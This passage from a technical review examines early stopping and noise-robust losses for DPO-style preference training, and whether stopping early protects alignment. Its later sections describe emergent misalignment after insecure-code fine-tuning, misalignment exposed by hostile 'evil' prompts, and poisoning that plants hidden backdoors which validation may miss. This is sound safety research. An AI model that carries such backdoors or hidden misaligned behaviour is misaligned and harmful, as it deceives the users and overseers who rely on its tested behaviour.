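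Because the rule counts pairs, it avoids the problem that growing margins cause for loss. The noise formula above still applies, and it still fails when errors depend on content. Averaging over tokens can reverse the sign of a pair's margin. If training raises the log-probability of a 200-token chosen response by 10 and that of a 50-token rejected response by 5, the ordinary DPO margin is positive. Per token, though, the chosen response gained 0.05 and the rejected one 0.1, so the rule counts this pair as a failure. Tamine and colleagues used the rule to measure the value of data sources, and their main results don't show how close the checkpoint it selects comes to the best one.

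The third rule uses the sign of the chosen reward, which is positive if training has made the chosen responses more likely than they were under the reference model. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 161 preference pairs from simulated customer-service tasks, trying 16 combinations of $\beta$, learning rate and number of steps. Three of these combinations illustrate the result.

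| $\beta$ | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Pair accuracy | Outcome on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best overall reward |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking tasks collapsed |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Airline and retail skills lost |

A developer who selected by margin or by accuracy would have picked the worst of these three models. The first two rows are the closest to a test of early stopping, since they differ only in the number of steps. Another 50 steps increased the margin by more than a third while the model became worse at the tasks. However, the evidence is thin because it comes from one model and very few pairs, without error bars, and because Tang built the pairs from the same tasks he used for evaluation.

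Checking that the chosen reward is positive can reveal when training is suppressing good responses, but it doesn't show whether the labels are right. In a flipped pair, the chosen response is the worse one, so a model that learns the error raises the chosen reward by making the worse response more likely. The chosen reward is exactly zero before DPO training starts, so a value just above zero may mean only that the model has barely changed.

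### Memorization and over-optimization

A decline late in training can come from memorizing wrong labels, from over-optimization, or from both. Cha and Cho's runs are a clear case of decline without wrong labels, because the oracle labelled every pair consistently with the target. The cause of the decline that Barla and colleagues saw is unclear because, although they flipped no labels, UltraFeedback already contains some wrong ones.

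Barla and colleagues trace over-optimization to responses that the data rarely covers. For a policy $\pi$, they measure coverage by averaging

$$\sum_a \frac{\pi(a \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid x)}$$

over prompts, where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. A low value means that the data covers the policy's responses well. One of their toy experiments has three possible responses, which appear in the data with probabilities of 4%, 93% and 3%, and the second is the best. The value is about 1.1 for a policy that always gives the second response and 33 for one that always gives the third.

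Guarantees for DPO depend on the worst value over all policies, which is 33 here. A few comparisons may make the third response look best by chance, and DPO cannot account for that uncertainty. The previous section described this danger for a single unlucky comparison.

Their remedy, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), trains several DPO-style models on separate parts of the data. It then caps each response's probability at the lowest value any model gives it, apart from a correction for scale. An unlucky comparison normally falls in only one part, so it misleads one model while the others keep the response's probability low. The same should be true of a single flipped pair, but not of an error that annotators repeat throughout the data.

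With two or three models, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, which makes the stopping time less important. Splitting the data further made the two 7-billion-parameter models worse, since each part became smaller. PEPO also beat two DPO variants designed to prevent over-optimization. On Llama, it won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting model, while the variants won 70.7% and 69.7%. Barla and colleagues used each method's result at its best epoch, so the differences aren't due to stopping the other methods at a bad time. But because PEPO could reduce both memorization and over-optimization, its success doesn't show which of them caused DPO's decline.

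Pairs whose labels are known to be flipped would help to distinguish memorization from over-optimization, because memorization lowers the fraction of these pairs that the model ranks correctly despite the wrong label. Over-optimization can lower the win rate while accuracy on clean pairs holds steady, because the damage may be in responses that don't appear in any stored pair.

The two problems can also begin at different times. If over-optimization starts halfway through the first epoch and memorization in the second, the best stopping point comes before any memorization. Early stopping would then improve the model for reasons unrelated to the order in which it learns correct and flipped pairs.

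### Stopping without validation data

Holding out pairs for validation leaves fewer for training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, avoid this with a method called Label Wave, which uses only the model's predictions on its own training examples. After each epoch, it counts the examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch:

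$$PC_t = \sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\,t} \neq \hat y_i^{\,t-1}\big].$$

It smooths this count by averaging over recent epochs and keeps the checkpoint where the average first reaches a minimum. Training continues for a set number of further checks in case the count falls again.

The method works because memorizing wrong labels also disturbs a classifier's predictions for correctly labelled images. While an image classifier learns general patterns, its predictions settle and the count of changed predictions falls. The count rises when the classifier starts to fit many of the wrong labels, at about the same time as the test error rises. In one experiment, more than half of the correctly labelled images no longer received stable correct predictions after this point. The count falls again much later, once the network has memorized the data, so the method uses the first minimum rather than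 the lowest one.

Label Wave came within 1 percentage point of the best test accuracy in nearly all of Yuan and colleagues' settings, which included random errors, instance-dependent errors and real annotators' mistakes. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label noise, it reached 81.6%, compared with 80.3% for hold-out validation using 5% of the data and 77.4% using 30%. Part of this advantage comes from training on more data. In a separate test, Label Wave's count tracked test accuracy more closely than hold-out validation did when both used the same number of examples.

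Yuan and colleagues tested the method on seven image datasets and one text-classification dataset, but not on preference pairs. Adapting it would be simple. A pair's prediction is the sign of its margin, so a developer could count the training pairs whose margin changes sign between checkpoints. Using a random sample of a few thousand pairs would keep the amount of computation low.

Several features of preference training could hide the signal, though. Near-ties have margins close to zero, so their order may change often without meaning much. Many runs last one epoch, so the developer would have to compare checkpoints within that epoch, before the model has seen any pair twice. Training schedules also often reduce the learning rate toward the end, which makes predictions more stable regardless of what the model is learning.

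The method also can't detect an error that causes no instability. If a model learned a bias the annotators share, the count would keep falling as the model applied that bias more consistently.

### Correcting for noise instead of stopping

Early stopping leaves the loss unchanged and limits how long the model trains on it. Other methods build the possibility of wrong labels into the loss, or change which pairs the model learns from. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) both assume that labels flip independently at one known rate $\varepsilon$. With $z$ as the labelled margin, their losses are

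$$\mathcal L_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(z) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-z),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(z) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

cDPO treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$. rDPO subtracts the reversed-label term, which makes its average over random flips equal to the DPO loss on clean labels. The table compares the two with ordinary DPO when 20% of labels flip and every pair has a definite true order.

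| Loss | First step, relative to clean labels | Where a margin shared by all pairs stops growing | Pull of a label that the model already fits with great confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60% | 1.39 | Close to 0 |
| cDPO | 36% | 0.75 | −0.2, which reduces the margin |
| rDPO | 100% | Never | 0.33 |

cDPO limits how strongly a model can memorize a flipped pair, because it stops pushing once the labelled margin reaches 1.39. At that point the model still ranks the pair wrongly, so cDPO makes memorization less extreme without preventing it. It also slows down learning from correct pairs.

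rDPO restores the full clean step, but only on average over all the ways in which labels might have flipped. A real dataset has one fixed set of flips. A model that can fit pairs individually lowers the rDPO loss without limit by pushing every pair toward its label, including the flipped ones. In DPO this pull fades as a label becomes well fitted, but in rDPO it never drops below 0.33 in this example. A model trained with rDPO for several epochs may therefore need early stopping more than one trained with DPO.

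Both methods also need a value for $\varepsilon$, which is hard to estimate for real data. If a developer assumes 10% when the true rate is 20%, rDPO no longer matches the clean loss, and the shared margin stalls at 1.95.

Reliability weighting replaces the single rate with a separate weight $w_i$ for each pair. In the method of Luo and colleagues, called RW-DPO, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\big[w_i\,\sigma(z_i) + (1-w_i)\,\sigma(-z_i)\big]$$

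plus a penalty for lowering $w_i$ below 1. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of one half makes the pair uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. Without the penalty, the method could explain away any label that the model contradicted. The penalty stops increasing once the weight is low enough, so a full reversal has a finite price. If the model gives a label a probability of 5%, reversing it cuts the pair's loss from 3.00 to 0.05, and the reversal pays off if the price is below about 2.9.

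RW-DPO divides each margin by the typical spread of the margins but doesn't subtract their average. Pairs that the model ranks as labelled therefore keep their full weight even if their margins are below average, which avoids a weakness of PLC-DPO's flip weights. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO's win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on unflipped labels. Repairing the added flips therefore can't explain all of the gain. Some of it may come from correcting errors already in the data or from making weaker updates on doubtful pairs.

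RW-DPO still depends on early learning because it starts from an ordinary DPO model. If that model has already memorized the flipped pairs, its predictions match the flipped labels and the method leaves those pairs' weights at 1. The consistency proof therefore assumes that the initial fit points in the right direction. Stopping the first stage early may be necessary for the correction to work.

Liang and colleagues' ROPO alternates between training with a noise-tolerant loss and filtering out suspicious pairs. It can discard a pair but never reverses one, so wrongly filtering out a good pair loses some data but doesn't train the model on a wrong preference. Collaborative reward modeling takes a similar approach for reward models. Semi-DPO, designed for image generators, first trains on pairs whose labels look consistent, then uses the resulting model to relabel the doubtful pairs. Like reliability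 weighting, it relies on the first model being mostly right.

Qu and colleagues look for a training signal that needs no trusted labels. They translate each prompt from English into Chinese and back, then adjust the weights of the training pairs so that the model's preference between the two responses stays the same after this rewording. This could catch a preference that depends on accidental wording, but it would miss a consistent bias, since a model that always favours the longer response will make the same choice however the prompt is worded.

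No published study appears to compare DPO with early stopping against cDPO, rDPO, ROPO, Semi-DPO or reliability weighting on the same flipped pairs. A fair comparison would save checkpoints at the same training steps for every method and choose among them by the same rule, because a correction that looks better than DPO at the end of training might have no advantage over DPO's best checkpoint.

The closest available comparison is in image classification. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, choosing the stopping point with Label Wave instead of a 5% hold-out set raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 1.3 percentage points. Replacing the ordinary loss with early-learning regularization, which Liu and colleagues built on the early-learning phenomenon, raised it by another 8.8 points, to 90.5%. Label Wave set the stopping point for both losses, so the second gain came from what the model learned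 before stopping.

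## Whether early stopping can serve as an alignment safeguard

Keeping an early checkpoint is cheap, and it may well improve a model trained on noisy preferences. The safeguard claim is stronger: a developer can rely on the stopped model to have the intended preferences, even though some labels favoured harmful responses. This depends on five premises:

- Harmful labels are a minority.
- Harmful labels do not form a simple pattern.
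- The model fits harmful labels late.
- The developer can detect the right moment to stop.
- A model that ranks held-out pairs well also behaves well in use.

### How well the premises hold

Most labels in a typical preference dataset are probably right. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the noise rate by having experts or a stronger language model re-annotate a random 5% of the data. But correct labels need to outnumber wrong ones within each kind of pair, and a small random sample can't establish that. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, the sample would contain 5,000 pairs, but only about five from a category that makes up 0.1% of the data. If three of those five labels looked wrong, the category's true error rate could easily be 30% or 70%. Sampling important categories more heavily would help, but only for categories the developer thought of.

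Random label flips have no pattern, so correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh them. But people also share tastes, which can skew labels in a consistent direction. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the chosen responses in preference datasets, and agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preference.

The way developers build a dataset can add further patterns. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studied preference pairs made from the outputs of two models. A simple classifier that used only formatting, such as bold text, could tell the models' outputs apart with AUROCs of 0.83 and 1.00. If one model supplies all the chosen responses, DPO can fit the labels by learning that model's formatting. Some suspected biases matter less. Verhoeven and colleagues found that features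 measuring sycophancy had little overall effect on how well their reward models ranked pairs.

The evidence for late fitting is the first-step calculation for random flips and the high losses that Zhang and colleagues found among flipped pairs. Even if the model fits flipped labels late, they affect its updates from the start of training. In DPO, a correct label adds $\sigma(-m)\nabla m$ to the update, and a flipped one adds $-\sigma(m)\nabla m$. Since $\sigma(-m)$ and $\sigma(m)$ sum to one, flipping a label changes the pair's contribution by $-\nabla m$, whatever the margin $m$.

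*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) assumes a log-linear model, in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features. The margin gradient $\nabla m$ for each pair therefore stays constant, and flipping a label shifts the loss gradient by the same amount at every step. The paper's defences build on this property. Early in training, the model learns the right preference only where correctly labelled pairs outweigh this shift.

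The right moment to stop is easiest to detect when clean accuracy falls sharply after its peak. The usual signals can fail when errors depend on content, but developers could add others. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits responses during reward-model training without changing their meaning, then measures how much the margins shift and how often the ranking reverses. It uses these measurements to give less weight to pairs that encourage shortcuts. Developers could also track the measurements across checkpoints, though they would reveal only shortcuts that the chosen edits affect. If a model learned the shortcut in its first few updates, there may be no good earlier checkpoint to return to.

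Ranking is most plausibly linked to behaviour while the model stays close to its reference model, where ranking accuracy and win rate tend to rise together. Even then, a small ranking flaw can lead to a large behavioural problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer responses in the data.

Targeted tests can reveal such flaws. *One Bias After Another* (2026) checks whether wordiness alone makes a reward model prefer an incorrect response, using mathematics questions whose correct answers can be short or long. Ordinary validation pairs may include few such cases. A developer can add targeted tests and examine what the model writes, but the assurance comes more from these checks than from the stopping rule.

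### The evidence from emergent misalignment

The strongest evidence that stopping early can prevent harm comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow harmful task makes it express harmful attitudes on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and a copy of each on secure code as a control. Each model then completed 240 sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

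The insecure-code model scored significantly worse than its twin in 7 of 23 runs. For each of these runs, Schreiber and Goldstein identified the latest checkpoint without a significant difference, which they called safe. The table shows how much of its final skill at writing insecure code the model had learned by that checkpoint.

| Model | Run | Safe checkpoint (of 40 steps) | Insecure-coding skill learned |
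|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, the safe checkpoint had at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI doesn't give customers access to intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained that model with 0.03 times the default learning rate instead. This reduced the alignment gap from 2.38 points to 0.56 and preserved 97.7% of task performance.

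The rule for choosing a safe checkpoint is lenient because a test can miss a real difference. If every checkpoint has a small gap that the test has an even chance of detecting, at least one of the last three would pass about 88% of the time and count as safe. Testing the selected checkpoint again on new prompts would reduce this problem.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tried to bring out hidden misalignment with hostile system prompts. Under a prompt labelled "evil", the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for its secure-code twin and 74% for the fully trained model. For Qwen3-235B, the early-stopped model's rate across three prompts was 43% to 48%, much closer to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% than to the twin's 21% to 27%. In Qwen3-235B, early stopping seems to have suppressed the misalignment on ordinary prompts without preventing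 it from forming.

Early stopping worked less well when the training task resembled the alignment test. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned. None had a safe checkpoint with 90% of its learning complete, measured by the fall in training loss, and one had no safe checkpoint at all. Similar failures occurred in the code experiments, where truthfulness declined significantly in 13 runs. In two of those runs, the decline began before the model had learned 6% of the coding task.

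In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found less separation between learning the task and becoming misaligned. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as training loss fell. They also tried different learning-rate schedules while training a model on risky financial advice, but no run had clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss.

The two studies may not conflict. A model's measured coding skill can level off while its training loss keeps falling, so misalignment can appear late relative to coding skill and still grow steadily as the loss falls. Financial advice may also be closer to the alignment questions than code is, as medical advice was.

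### Why harmful examples differ from flipped pairs

Schreiber and Goldstein used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. All the examples in the insecure-code runs were harmful, so there was no correct majority to outweigh a harmful minority. Early stopping must therefore have worked for a different reason from the one that should protect a model from randomly flipped pairs.

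The researchers wanted the models to learn the harmful task, insecure coding. A checkpoint that had learned 93% of this skill had not yet become measurably misaligned elsewhere. With flipped pairs, however, a developer wants the model to learn nothing from the wrong labels.

Memorization probably does not explain the late misalignment, because each run passed through the data only once. By step 8, a model had trained on about 1,000 examples, and every later step used new ones. Most of these models also learned a narrow task before broader harmful behaviour, whereas in early learning the general pattern comes first.

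The study supports the more general practice of testing behaviour at several checkpoints, which can detect important changes in a model even when its task performance barely moves. But choosing a safe checkpoint required comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on harmless data. For preference training, the comparison model would have to be trained on correct labels, and a developer who had those labels would use them to train the actual model.

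### A shared taste for long answers

A simple bias can be strongest early in training. Suppose a developer wants a model to prefer the better-reasoned response. The labels favour that response in 75% of pairs and, independently, the longer response in 60%. Suppose also that the model's length feature is twice the size of its quality feature.

In the first step, a feature's effect on the margin is proportional to its agreement with the labels above chance, multiplied by the square of its size. Size counts twice because it affects both how fast the feature's weight grows and how much that weight changes the margin. The effects are therefore in the ratio

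$$\text{quality: } (2 \times 0.75 - 1) \times 1^2 = 0.5, \qquad \text{length: } (2 \times 0.6 - 1) \times 2^2 = 0.8.$$

When the better response is shorter, length wins and the model ranks the pair wrongly. If training continues until the logistic loss reaches its minimum, and the model memorizes nothing, the effects become

$$\text{quality: } \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 1.10, \qquad \text{length: } \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41.$$

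Early training favoured length, the larger feature. Longer training gave more influence to quality, which predicted the labels better, so the model came to prefer the better response even when it was shorter. Stopping early would therefore have left the model more biased towards length. If the labels had followed length more reliably than quality, further training wouldn't have removed this bias either.

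A preference for compliant responses could develop in the same way. The reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained favoured long responses and compliant ones on new pairs, but the researchers did not measure when these preferences appeared.

A developer could instead correct the bias in the data, for example by balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses. This has drawbacks too, because longer answers sometimes contain more useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* also warns that reducing one bias can shift a model toward other features correlated with that bias.

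### A rare but vital safety preference

Suppose 100 of 100,000 training pairs teach a model to refuse requests for help with violence, while 30,000 teach it to explain things clearly. If the two groups use separate features of equal size, the model takes 300 times as long to reach a given margin on the refusal pairs as on the explanation pairs. It may take even longer if thousands of other pairs reward compliance, because those pairs could first push the model away from refusing.

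Average accuracy would barely show whether the model had learned to refuse. Misranking every refusal pair would lower clean accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and a validation set of 2,000 pairs would contain about two refusal pairs. If memorizing flipped pairs elsewhere in the data began to lower clean accuracy before the model had learned to refuse, stopping at peak accuracy would limit memorization but leave the model without the safety preference.

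Noise can also make a safety preference harder to learn even when the preference isn't rare. In Im and Li's experiments, accuracy on statements about removing safety precautions fell at lower noise rates than accuracy on the other set did.

If the starting model already refuses these requests, early stopping can help preserve that behaviour by limiting how much training changes the model. But it also preserves the starting model's faults, including any failure to refuse that the 100 pairs were supposed to correct.

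A better solution is to test refusals separately and give the pairs that teach them more weight in training. To show with 95% confidence that a model misranks fewer than 1% of refusal pairs, a developer would need the model to rank about 300 held-out pairs without error, three times as many as the training set contains. The developer would also have to check whether the model actually refuses, since a correct ranking doesn't guarantee it.

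### A sincere minority view

Suppose 80% of users want detailed answers and 20% want short ones. A model that has learned only the majority preference will favour detail for everyone. Its clean accuracy is 100% if the majority's view is treated as correct, so early stopping appears to have protected it from wrong labels, but its accuracy is 80% when measured against what each user wanted.

Whether further training would help depends on the prompts. If people who want short answers also tend to write short questions, the model could learn to adjust its answers to the user. Stopping before it learned this would leave the minority with answers that suit them less well. If nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two groups, the model can only memorize individual choices with further training, which won't help new users.

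Verhoeven and colleagues found a possible example in PRISM, one of the two datasets of user ratings they studied. Opinionated answers to controversial political questions were common among pairs on which the reward models did only moderately well, whether or not the models had trained on those pairs. We would expect this if users disagreed about similar answers, but it doesn't show whether the models learned majority views before minority ones.

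A developer can reduce the problem by recording who gave each label and measuring accuracy separately for different groups. The developer can then decide whether to offer different behaviour to different users or apply one standard to all. One standard is sometimes right, for example when a minority wants help with violence. A peak in average accuracy doesn't show which option is right, because the choice depends on which preferences the model should follow.

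### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker who changes labels has no reason to choose them at random. Im and Li expect a weaker guarantee when an attacker can choose which examples to corrupt, because the analysis must then allow for the worst possible choice.

Even a small share of harmful data may be unsafe. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned training data that had little effect by itself. When they added similar clean data, models learned a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears mainly when a particular cue is present. They suggest that the clean examples help a model associate the behaviour with the cue.

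The experiments show that a harmful subset can look harmless when tested alone, and that adding clean data doesn't always dilute its effect. They used supervised training, so they don't show that the same happens with preference pairs. The usual stopping signals could also fail to detect a backdoor. If no validation pair contains the cue that triggers it, validation accuracy may keep rising while the model learns the hidden behaviour.

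### What a principled safeguard would require

A principled safeguard needs a noise model, which states how labels can go wrong, and a guarantee that holds under that model. It also needs a stopping signal that developers can measure, and tests of how the trained model behaves.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a stopping rule that comes close to this standard in a simpler setting. They studied agents in small simulated environments, trained on a proxy reward $R_1$ that differed from the true reward. The developer supplies an angle $\theta$ as an upper limit on the difference between the two rewards. At 0°, both rank all policies in the same order. Training stops at policy $\pi_i$ when

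$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert.$$

$J$ is the expected proxy reward, and $\eta$ measures how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. $M$ removes the parts of the proxy reward that can't affect the ranking of policies. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour, and $\lVert M R_1 \rVert$ is its maximum. With $\theta = 30°$, training stops when the left side falls below half that maximum. Beyond this point, at least one possible true reward within the allowed angle would fall.

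In the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell during ordinary training in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than $\theta$, the rule can fail to prevent the fall.

Preference training has no comparable limit that developers can readily measure. If annotators share a mistaken taste, the learned reward may be far from the true one, and developers can't find out how far by collecting more labels from the same people. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ with an expensive but accurate source, such as expert judgement. For a language model, those experts would have to judge a wide range of behaviour, including rare cases.

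The closest guarantee for stopping DPO or IPO early is Im and Li's theorem, which covers randomly flipped preference labels and very short training. It doesn't show which checkpoint is best in an ordinary training run or guarantee that the model will write good responses.

Changing the loss can provide a more explicit guarantee than early stopping. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proves an error bound for rDPO when labels flip at random with a known probability $\varepsilon$. Noise multiplies the bound for clean data by about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.7 at 20% noise and 5 at 40%. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* gives worst-case bounds when an attacker can flip only a limited number of labels. These bounds apply to log-linear models, and extending them to full language models is an open problem.

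The theory behind early stopping doesn't model the errors annotators actually make, and it offers no guarantee for a realistic training run. Validation accuracy can help developers choose a checkpoint when labelling errors are random, but it can favour the wrong one when annotators share a bias. Developers can already use behaviour tests to catch some of these failures, whichever checkpoint they choose.

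Early stopping makes most sense as a precaution when label errors are mostly random and training makes several passes through the data. The developer should save several checkpoints and compare their responses on new prompts, with separate tests for refusals, short correct answers and groups of users who disagree. The comparison should include later checkpoints, because an early one may be more biased or may not yet have learned a rare safety preference.
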